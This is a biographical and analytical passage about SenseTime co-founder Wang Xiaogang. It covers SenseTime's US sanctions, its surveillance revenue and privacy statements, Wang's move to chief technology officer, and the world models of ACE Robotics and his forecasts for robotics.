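After the Entity List decision, MIT put its partnership with SenseTime under review. The partnership was to fund 27 projects in fields such as linguistics and biology. The South China Morning Post goes further, writing that the doors of American universities "slammed shut". One Giant Leap's later profile still lists MIT among the universities that Wang's research institute set up joint work with, but does not state whether any of that work continued.

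Wang called the break "disappointing" when the newspaper interviewed him in 2021. He added that SenseTime was still open to every partnership and complied with the law wherever it did business.

In 2020 the Commerce Department changed the entry on its list from SenseTime in general to one subsidiary, Beijing SenseTime. The company told investors that the listing had had no material effect, but it had to move the files of its phone, car and chip businesses to separate storage and bar employees of the Beijing subsidiary from any project that used items under American export control. As a result, some of Wang's researchers could not work with others.

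### Wang on surveillance and privacy

In the same interview, Wang said that surveillance was not a business focus and declined to elaborate or break down the revenue. The newspaper, citing local media, put the share of revenue from public security and surveillance at about 30%.

The prospectus supplied part of the missing breakdown. SenseTime divided its business into four segments. The largest, Smart City, sells city governments software to analyse their camera and sensor data. The Standard's *Testing time for SenseTime IPO* puts Smart City's share at more than 47% for the first half of 2021.

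| What the figure covers | Period | Share of SenseTime's revenue | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public security and surveillance | Reported in 2021 | About 30% | Local media |
| Smart City | First half of 2021 | Over 47% | Prospectus |
| Customers in Xinjiang | 2019 | 0.6% | Prospectus |
| Customers in Xinjiang | First half of 2021 | 0% | Prospectus |
| Smart City | 2023 | Under 10% | Annual report |

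Smart City covers more than surveillance. SenseTime's examples include damaged roads, blocked emergency exits, flooding, illegal parking and uncollected rubbish. The company publishes no separate figure for software used to watch people, so the 30% and Wang's answer cannot be checked exactly.

Still, his answer is hard to accept as a description of the company in 2021. Smart City, the segment that sold software for analysing cities' cameras and sensors, brought in nearly half the revenue, more than any other, so at least some of that work was presumably a focus. Perhaps Wang was thinking of where the company was going. He named cars and the metaverse (shared virtual worlds) as its two fastest-growing directions, and by 2023 Smart City had shrunk to less than a tenth of revenue.

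Public bodies pay slowly, and that would have been reason enough for the retreat. In June 2021, Smart City customers owed SenseTime 2.16 billion yuan, more than twice what all its other customers owed together. Ethical doubts may also have played a part.

On privacy, Wang said, "We do not have access to customers' data in general." He added that if customers asked SenseTime to process their data, it would protect the data and prevent misuse. The prospectus describes the exceptions in more detail. SenseTime uses customers' data to develop software for them and destroys it when the contract ends. For some services, it processes personal information on cloud servers as it comes in, without copying it to its own platform. It masks faces and licence plates before training a model. This is the company's own account of its rules, and it is compatible with what Wang said.

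Wang's answer was about whether SenseTime sees the pictures, but the US government was concerned with what customers do with the software. A police force that keeps every picture to itself can still use the software to search for Uyghurs. The security certificates Wang mentioned in the interview don't address that concern either, since they cover how a company manages information.

SenseTime generally requires customers to promise not to use its technology for illegal, unethical or inappropriate purposes, and it can end the contract if they break that promise. An ethics council can reject a new product or stop an existing one. In 2021, four of its six members were senior managers of SenseTime, one was an independent director and one was an outside law professor. A ban on illegal use would not have settled the argument over Xinjiang, because the company's defence was that its sales were legal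 in China. The effect of the rules therefore depends on what the company considers unethical, which Wang did not discuss.

### The listing and Tang's death

The Treasury made its accusation and banned American investment in SenseTime on 10 December 2021, just before the company was due to sell its shares. Three days later SenseTime postponed the sale and promised to refund applicants, in a notice that names Wang as one of its four executive directors (SenseTime (2021)). It then revised the prospectus and relaunched the sale, and trading began in Hong Kong on 30 December.

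The listing made Wang an executive director of a public company. It also gave him more voting power than his shareholding alone would have, because he was one of the few people whose shares carried extra votes. Tang remained the controlling shareholder.

Tang died on 15 December 2023. SenseTime's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) lists three remaining executive directors: Xu Li, Wang and Xu Bing. Of the three, only Wang had research as his main responsibility. Apart from his time at MIT, he had worked under or alongside Tang for more than twenty years, and Tang had set SenseTime's research strategy. Wang was still chief scientist in 2024. Lin later took over that title and also joined the board, and Wang became chief technology officer.

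## Chief technology officer of SenseTime and chairman of ACE Robotics

Wang became chief technology officer between late April and late July 2026. SenseTime's *Annual Report 2025*, which the company filed with the Hong Kong stock exchange on 27 April, lists him as chief scientist. By 28 July the company's website listed him as chief technology officer and executive vice president, and Lin Dahua as chief scientist. The title in the annual report was probably current, because the company had revised Wang's biography for the report, giving him over 96,000 citations and an h-index of 140, well above the figures on the website.

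SenseTime gives no reason for the change on its website. Lin became an executive vice president too, so it looks more like a reshuffle of titles than a demotion for Wang. The business had also moved towards Lin's field, large models, so it made sense to name him chief scientist. In the first half of 2026, generative AI brought in 79.9% of SenseTime's revenue and computer vision only 17.1%. Perhaps Wang also wanted a post that was easier to combine with running a robotics company, though the job of chief technology officer is also demanding.

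Wang has good reasons to stay at SenseTime. At the end of 2025 he owned about 1.3% of the shares but had 5.66% of the votes, because some of his shares carry ten votes each. Xu Li was the only other person who still held such shares. In September 2025 shareholders also approved an award to Wang of 200 million shares, worth about HK$524 million at the time. He receives them in half-yearly instalments between 2026 and 2031 if he meets performance targets.

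### ACE Robotics

SenseTime calls its present structure "1+X", where 1 is the core business and X is a group of ventures in particular industries. Each venture has its own manager incentives and outside investors, and SenseTime supplies them all with computing power and base models. According to DoNews' *商汤*, a running list of news about the company, six of these ventures had raised about 1.8 billion yuan by July 2025.

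According to a report from 23 July 2025, SenseTime would set up an independent company for embodied AI, which acts in the physical world through robots or other machines. That company was ACE Robotics (大晓机器人). Wang is its chairman, and the machine learning researcher Tao Dacheng is its chief scientist. Wang had once run SenseTime's car division. A month after the report, SenseTime stopped including its self-driving business in its consolidated accounts.

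ACE raised money in February and June 2026. SenseTime's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) mentions new institutional financing for ACE but gives no amounts. It is less clear how much of ACE SenseTime owns. 钛媒体's *“商汤宇宙”成型了* ("The SenseTime universe has taken shape"), a Chinese business article from July 2026, calls ACE a subsidiary, which would normally mean that SenseTime controls it. SenseTime calls ACE an "ecosystem partner", a looser term that covers both companies it incubated and companies it only bought shares in. Its business review gives no percentage for its stake.

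ACE was not among the four X businesses that brought SenseTime revenue in the second half of 2025. One of the four was "home robotics", but this appears to be a separate venture that sells chess-playing robots for children. Either ACE had no sales yet or SenseTime did not count them as its own.

The annual report does not show how Wang divides his time. His biography there includes his chairmanship of the augmented reality alliance but omits ACE. Under competing businesses, SenseTime discloses that he owns 14.45% of Chengdu Xinzhouruishi, a company that makes "intelligent security products", which is more than the 13.50% owned by a SenseTime subsidiary. His stake seems slightly at odds with his statement in 2021 that surveillance was not a focus for SenseTime, although a minority shareholder need not have any part in running a company.

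ACE can affect SenseTime's results long before it earns much. SenseTime made a net profit of 617 million yuan in the first half of 2026, its first since the listing, and attributed it partly to a rise in the value of companies it had incubated or invested in. It lost 386 million yuan on its adjusted measure, which excludes such gains. SenseTime doesn't say how much of the rise came from ACE. Investors' hopes for a venture can raise its valuation and therefore SenseTime's profit, so SenseTime could benefit from Wang's predictions of a breakthrough in robotics.

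### Two ways to control a robot

The most direct way to teach a robot is to show it what to do. A person steers a robot arm to put a cup on a shelf, perhaps hundreds of times, while a computer records the camera picture, the instruction ("put the cup on the shelf") and the movement at each moment. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that takes the picture and the instruction and produces the movement:

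movement = π(picture, instruction)

Here π is the network. In the simplest form of training, the computer adjusts π to make this sum small over all the recorded moments:

Σ (movement π produces − movement the person made)²

This is imitation learning, the main way most VLAs learn. They often start from a base model trained on pictures and text from the internet.

A well-known weakness of imitation is that the robot can stray from anything a person demonstrated. If it has a 1% chance of doing so at each step, its chance of getting through 100 steps without straying is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once the arm has knocked the cup over, the network receives a picture unlike those it learned from, and its next movement may make things worse. More demonstrations help, particularly of people recovering from mistakes, but they can't cover every situation.

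A world model learns something else, namely what happens next:

next scene = W(present scene, movement)

A robot can use a world model to test movements before making them. If a cup stands near the edge of a table, the computer might predict the results of pushing it from the left and of gripping it from above. It gives a low score to the movement that makes the cup fall, and the robot carries out the other. The computer then checks the actual result and repeats the process. A world model can also learn from ordinary video, since a film of a falling cup shows how things fall even if no robot was involved.

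But predictions take computing time. Comparing ten plans, each 20 steps long, can take 200 predictions, while a VLA produces one movement. Errors also add up, because each prediction starts from the last. And searching for the best plan tends to pick out plans the model has overrated. If ten plans are all bad, and the model has a 5% chance of wrongly rating any one of them as excellent, there is about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one will look excellent and the robot will choose it.

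### Wang's case for a single model

Wang wants one network that interprets a scene, generates pictures of possible futures and predicts the effects of actions. LiveNews.co.nz's *ACE ROBOTICS Unveils Kairos 3.1 and Expands Its Embodied AI Stack* (2026), a company press release, describes how ACE tries to do this. ACE's world model, Kairos 3.1, converts camera images, instructions, force and touch signals, and records of movements into one shared internal code. The model breaks a long task into parts, simulates several courses of action, ranks them and carries out the best. It then compares the result with the goal and adjusts.

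The argument for the shared code is that separate parts lose information when they pass results to each other. If the part that interprets pictures outputs only "cup on table", the part that plans the movement can't account for the cup being wet or half its base hanging over the edge. In a single network, such details can affect the movement even if nobody planned for them. Training can also improve the whole network together, so that an error in the movement changes how the network interprets the picture.

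This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Engineers can test separate parts one at a time and replace a weak one. If a robot run by a single network drops the cup, it is harder to find out whether the network misjudged the cup's position, its weight or the grip. A system with separate parts can also adopt a better general model as soon as somebody releases one, which matters when general models improve every few months. The simpler VLA also does not predict details irrelevant to the job, such as the pattern on the tablecloth.

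A fair test would use the same data and computing power to train both kinds of system, and the same robot to run them. None of ACE's published claims described below is based on such a test. The company also develops VLAs, so it does not rely solely on Wang's preferred design.

### What ACE has released

The Kairos models are called Kaiwu (开悟, roughly "awakening") in Chinese. ACE develops them jointly with SenseTime, and Wang holds senior positions at both companies. All the figures in the table come from the companies themselves.

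| Model | Released | Type | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos 3.0 | December 2025 | World model, 4 billion parameters | 72 times faster than Cosmos 2.5, Nvidia's world model |
| ACE-Ego | June 2026 | VLA | 72.8% average success on the RoboCasa GR1 tabletop test |
| Kairos 3.1 | July 2026 | World model, 8 billion parameters | Responds in 125 milliseconds |
| ACE-Brain-0.6 | October 2026 | Model for spatial perception | |

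SenseTime calls Kairos 3.0 the first open-source "embodied native world model" to combine understanding, generation and prediction. This category is narrow, so being first in it is not hard. The speed comparison with Cosmos is more interesting, because a robot needs predictions in time to act on them. SenseTime ran the comparison on Nvidia's A800 chip but does not give the size of the Cosmos model or the length and resolution of the videos, all of which affect speed. It also reports that it trained Kairos entirely on Chinese computing clusters, which is useful to a company with a subsidiary on the US Entity List.

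A response time of 125 milliseconds allows eight responses a second. A hand moving at one metre per second travels 12.5 centimetres between responses, which is too far for catching a slipping glass but acceptable for many slower jobs. Each response can also contain several movements for the robot to carry out with a faster, simpler controller. SenseTime says the 8-billion-parameter version can run on the robot itself, so the robot does not depend on a connection to a data centre.

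ACE made ACE-Ego with MMLab at CUHK. Gasgoo's *ACE ROBOTICS Teams Up With CUHK to Open-source New Model ACE-Ego* (2026) describes it as one "brain" for several types of robot and reports its 72.8% success rate in a RoboCasa simulation as a record. In this test, a virtual humanoid robot handles objects on a table. Even in simulation, more than a quarter of the attempts failed. If success in one task did not affect the others, the robot would complete three such tasks in a row about 39% of the time.

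ACE-Brain-0.6 followed on 19 October, according to TechNode's *SenseTime co-founder’s ACE Robotics releases model for robot spatial perception* (2026). Spatial perception covers questions such as which of two boxes is nearer and whether a hand will fit between them. Wang has worked on extracting this kind of information from images for most of his career, though the earlier systems only identified what was in the images and did not handle objects.

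In July ACE held a forum at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where a group of research and industry bodies launched PHYSICAL IQ, a common test for embodied AI. More than 20 universities and industry partners took part. A common test would be useful because each company can currently choose the test on which it does best. Launching it at ACE's forum makes it less convincing, since ACE will presumably want a high score.

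### When robots will improve

Language models learned from the vast amount of text on the internet. There is no comparable store of robot movements, and a video of somebody opening a jar does not record how hard they twisted the lid. Chen (2026) reported from the Shanghai conference in *China's robot firms' lament* that Chinese robot companies lacked both enough data and a good "brain". ACE collects such data with a system called the Ambient Capture Engine, and released its second version in July.

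In August Wang forecast a "ChatGPT moment" for robot brains by the end of 2027. Gulf Times' *ACE Robotics chairman says robot brains will have 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026), a Reuters story, describes this as a breakthrough comparable to the one ChatGPT brought to the use of AI. Wang said it would depend on having about ten million hours of data. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is a year's work for 5,000 people, which is expensive but possible for a well-funded industry.

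On 25 November he expected rapid advances within a few months to a year. He credited general models such as OpenAI's Astra, which he said reduce the need for collected data. The latest date in his forecast had changed only from December to November 2027, and "rapid advances" is a weaker prediction than a "ChatGPT moment". His reasoning had changed more. In August he saw progress as dependent on an industry gathering a huge quantity of data, but by November he saw part of the solution coming from companies building AI for other purposes.

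He may well be right. A general model already contains a lot of knowledge about kitchens, tools and the order in which people do things, so robot data can be mostly about movement and touch. But if a robot company can get most of the "brain" from OpenAI or a Chinese competitor, ACE's own models and data collection are worth less, unless movement and touch turn out to be the hard part.

Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, was more cautious. In August he thought the breakthrough was at least two to three years away, which means August 2028 at the earliest. If both men meant the same event, at least one will be wrong. Unitree also sells robots and would gain from optimism, which makes its founder's caution more persuasive. But Wang Xiaogang made his prediction in November, after three more months of progress in general models.

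"ChatGPT moment" is also a vague standard. ChatGPT spread quickly because anyone with a web browser could use it, but somebody has to build, deliver and repair every robot, so a robot brain could improve dramatically in 2027 without many people noticing for years. Wang's forecast would be easier to check if he had named a task, a setting and a success rate.

### Safety and the order of markets

Wang expects robots to work in businesses before homes, because robots in homes must be very safe and reliable. ACE started with products for businesses. In July it announced systems for hospitality, outdoor services and instant retail, in which shops deliver goods soon after customers order them.

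The arithmetic supports him. A household robot that did 50 small jobs a day with a 99% success rate would fail once every two days on average. At ACE-Ego's 72.8% success rate, it would fail about 14 times a day. Most failures would be harmless, such as a sock left on the floor, but a few could involve a hot pan or a child. A warehouse can mark off the robot's area, keep the shelves in the same place and have an employee nearby who knows how to stop the machine, but a family can't live that way. "Business" settings are not all equally safe, though, because hotels and streets are harder to control than warehouses.

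At the July launch, Wang contrasted a faulty picture or paragraph with a robot's mistake. "In the physical world, an incorrect action can have real consequences," he said, and he presented Kairos 3.1 as a way to make robots more reliable in complex and uncertain surroundings. A world model could help, since a robot that predicts a spill can choose another movement. It offers much less protection when the prediction is wrong, which is most likely in unusual situations. The Nobel laureate economist Thomas Sargent spoke at the same forum about the limits of current systems in rare and unfamiliar situations.

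A drawback of the single-model design is that if one network both proposes a movement and predicts its result, the same error can make both wrong. A network that mistakes a glass door for an open doorway may plan a path through it and also predict that the path is clear. A separate check, even a crude sensor that stops the robot when it gets too close to something, would be less likely to fail at the same time. ACE may well use such checks in its products, and ordinary industrial robots have long had them.

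Wang's remarks here are about whether a robot does its job correctly. They do not cover who should be liable when it fails, what governments should require before a company sells one, or the wider risks of AI.
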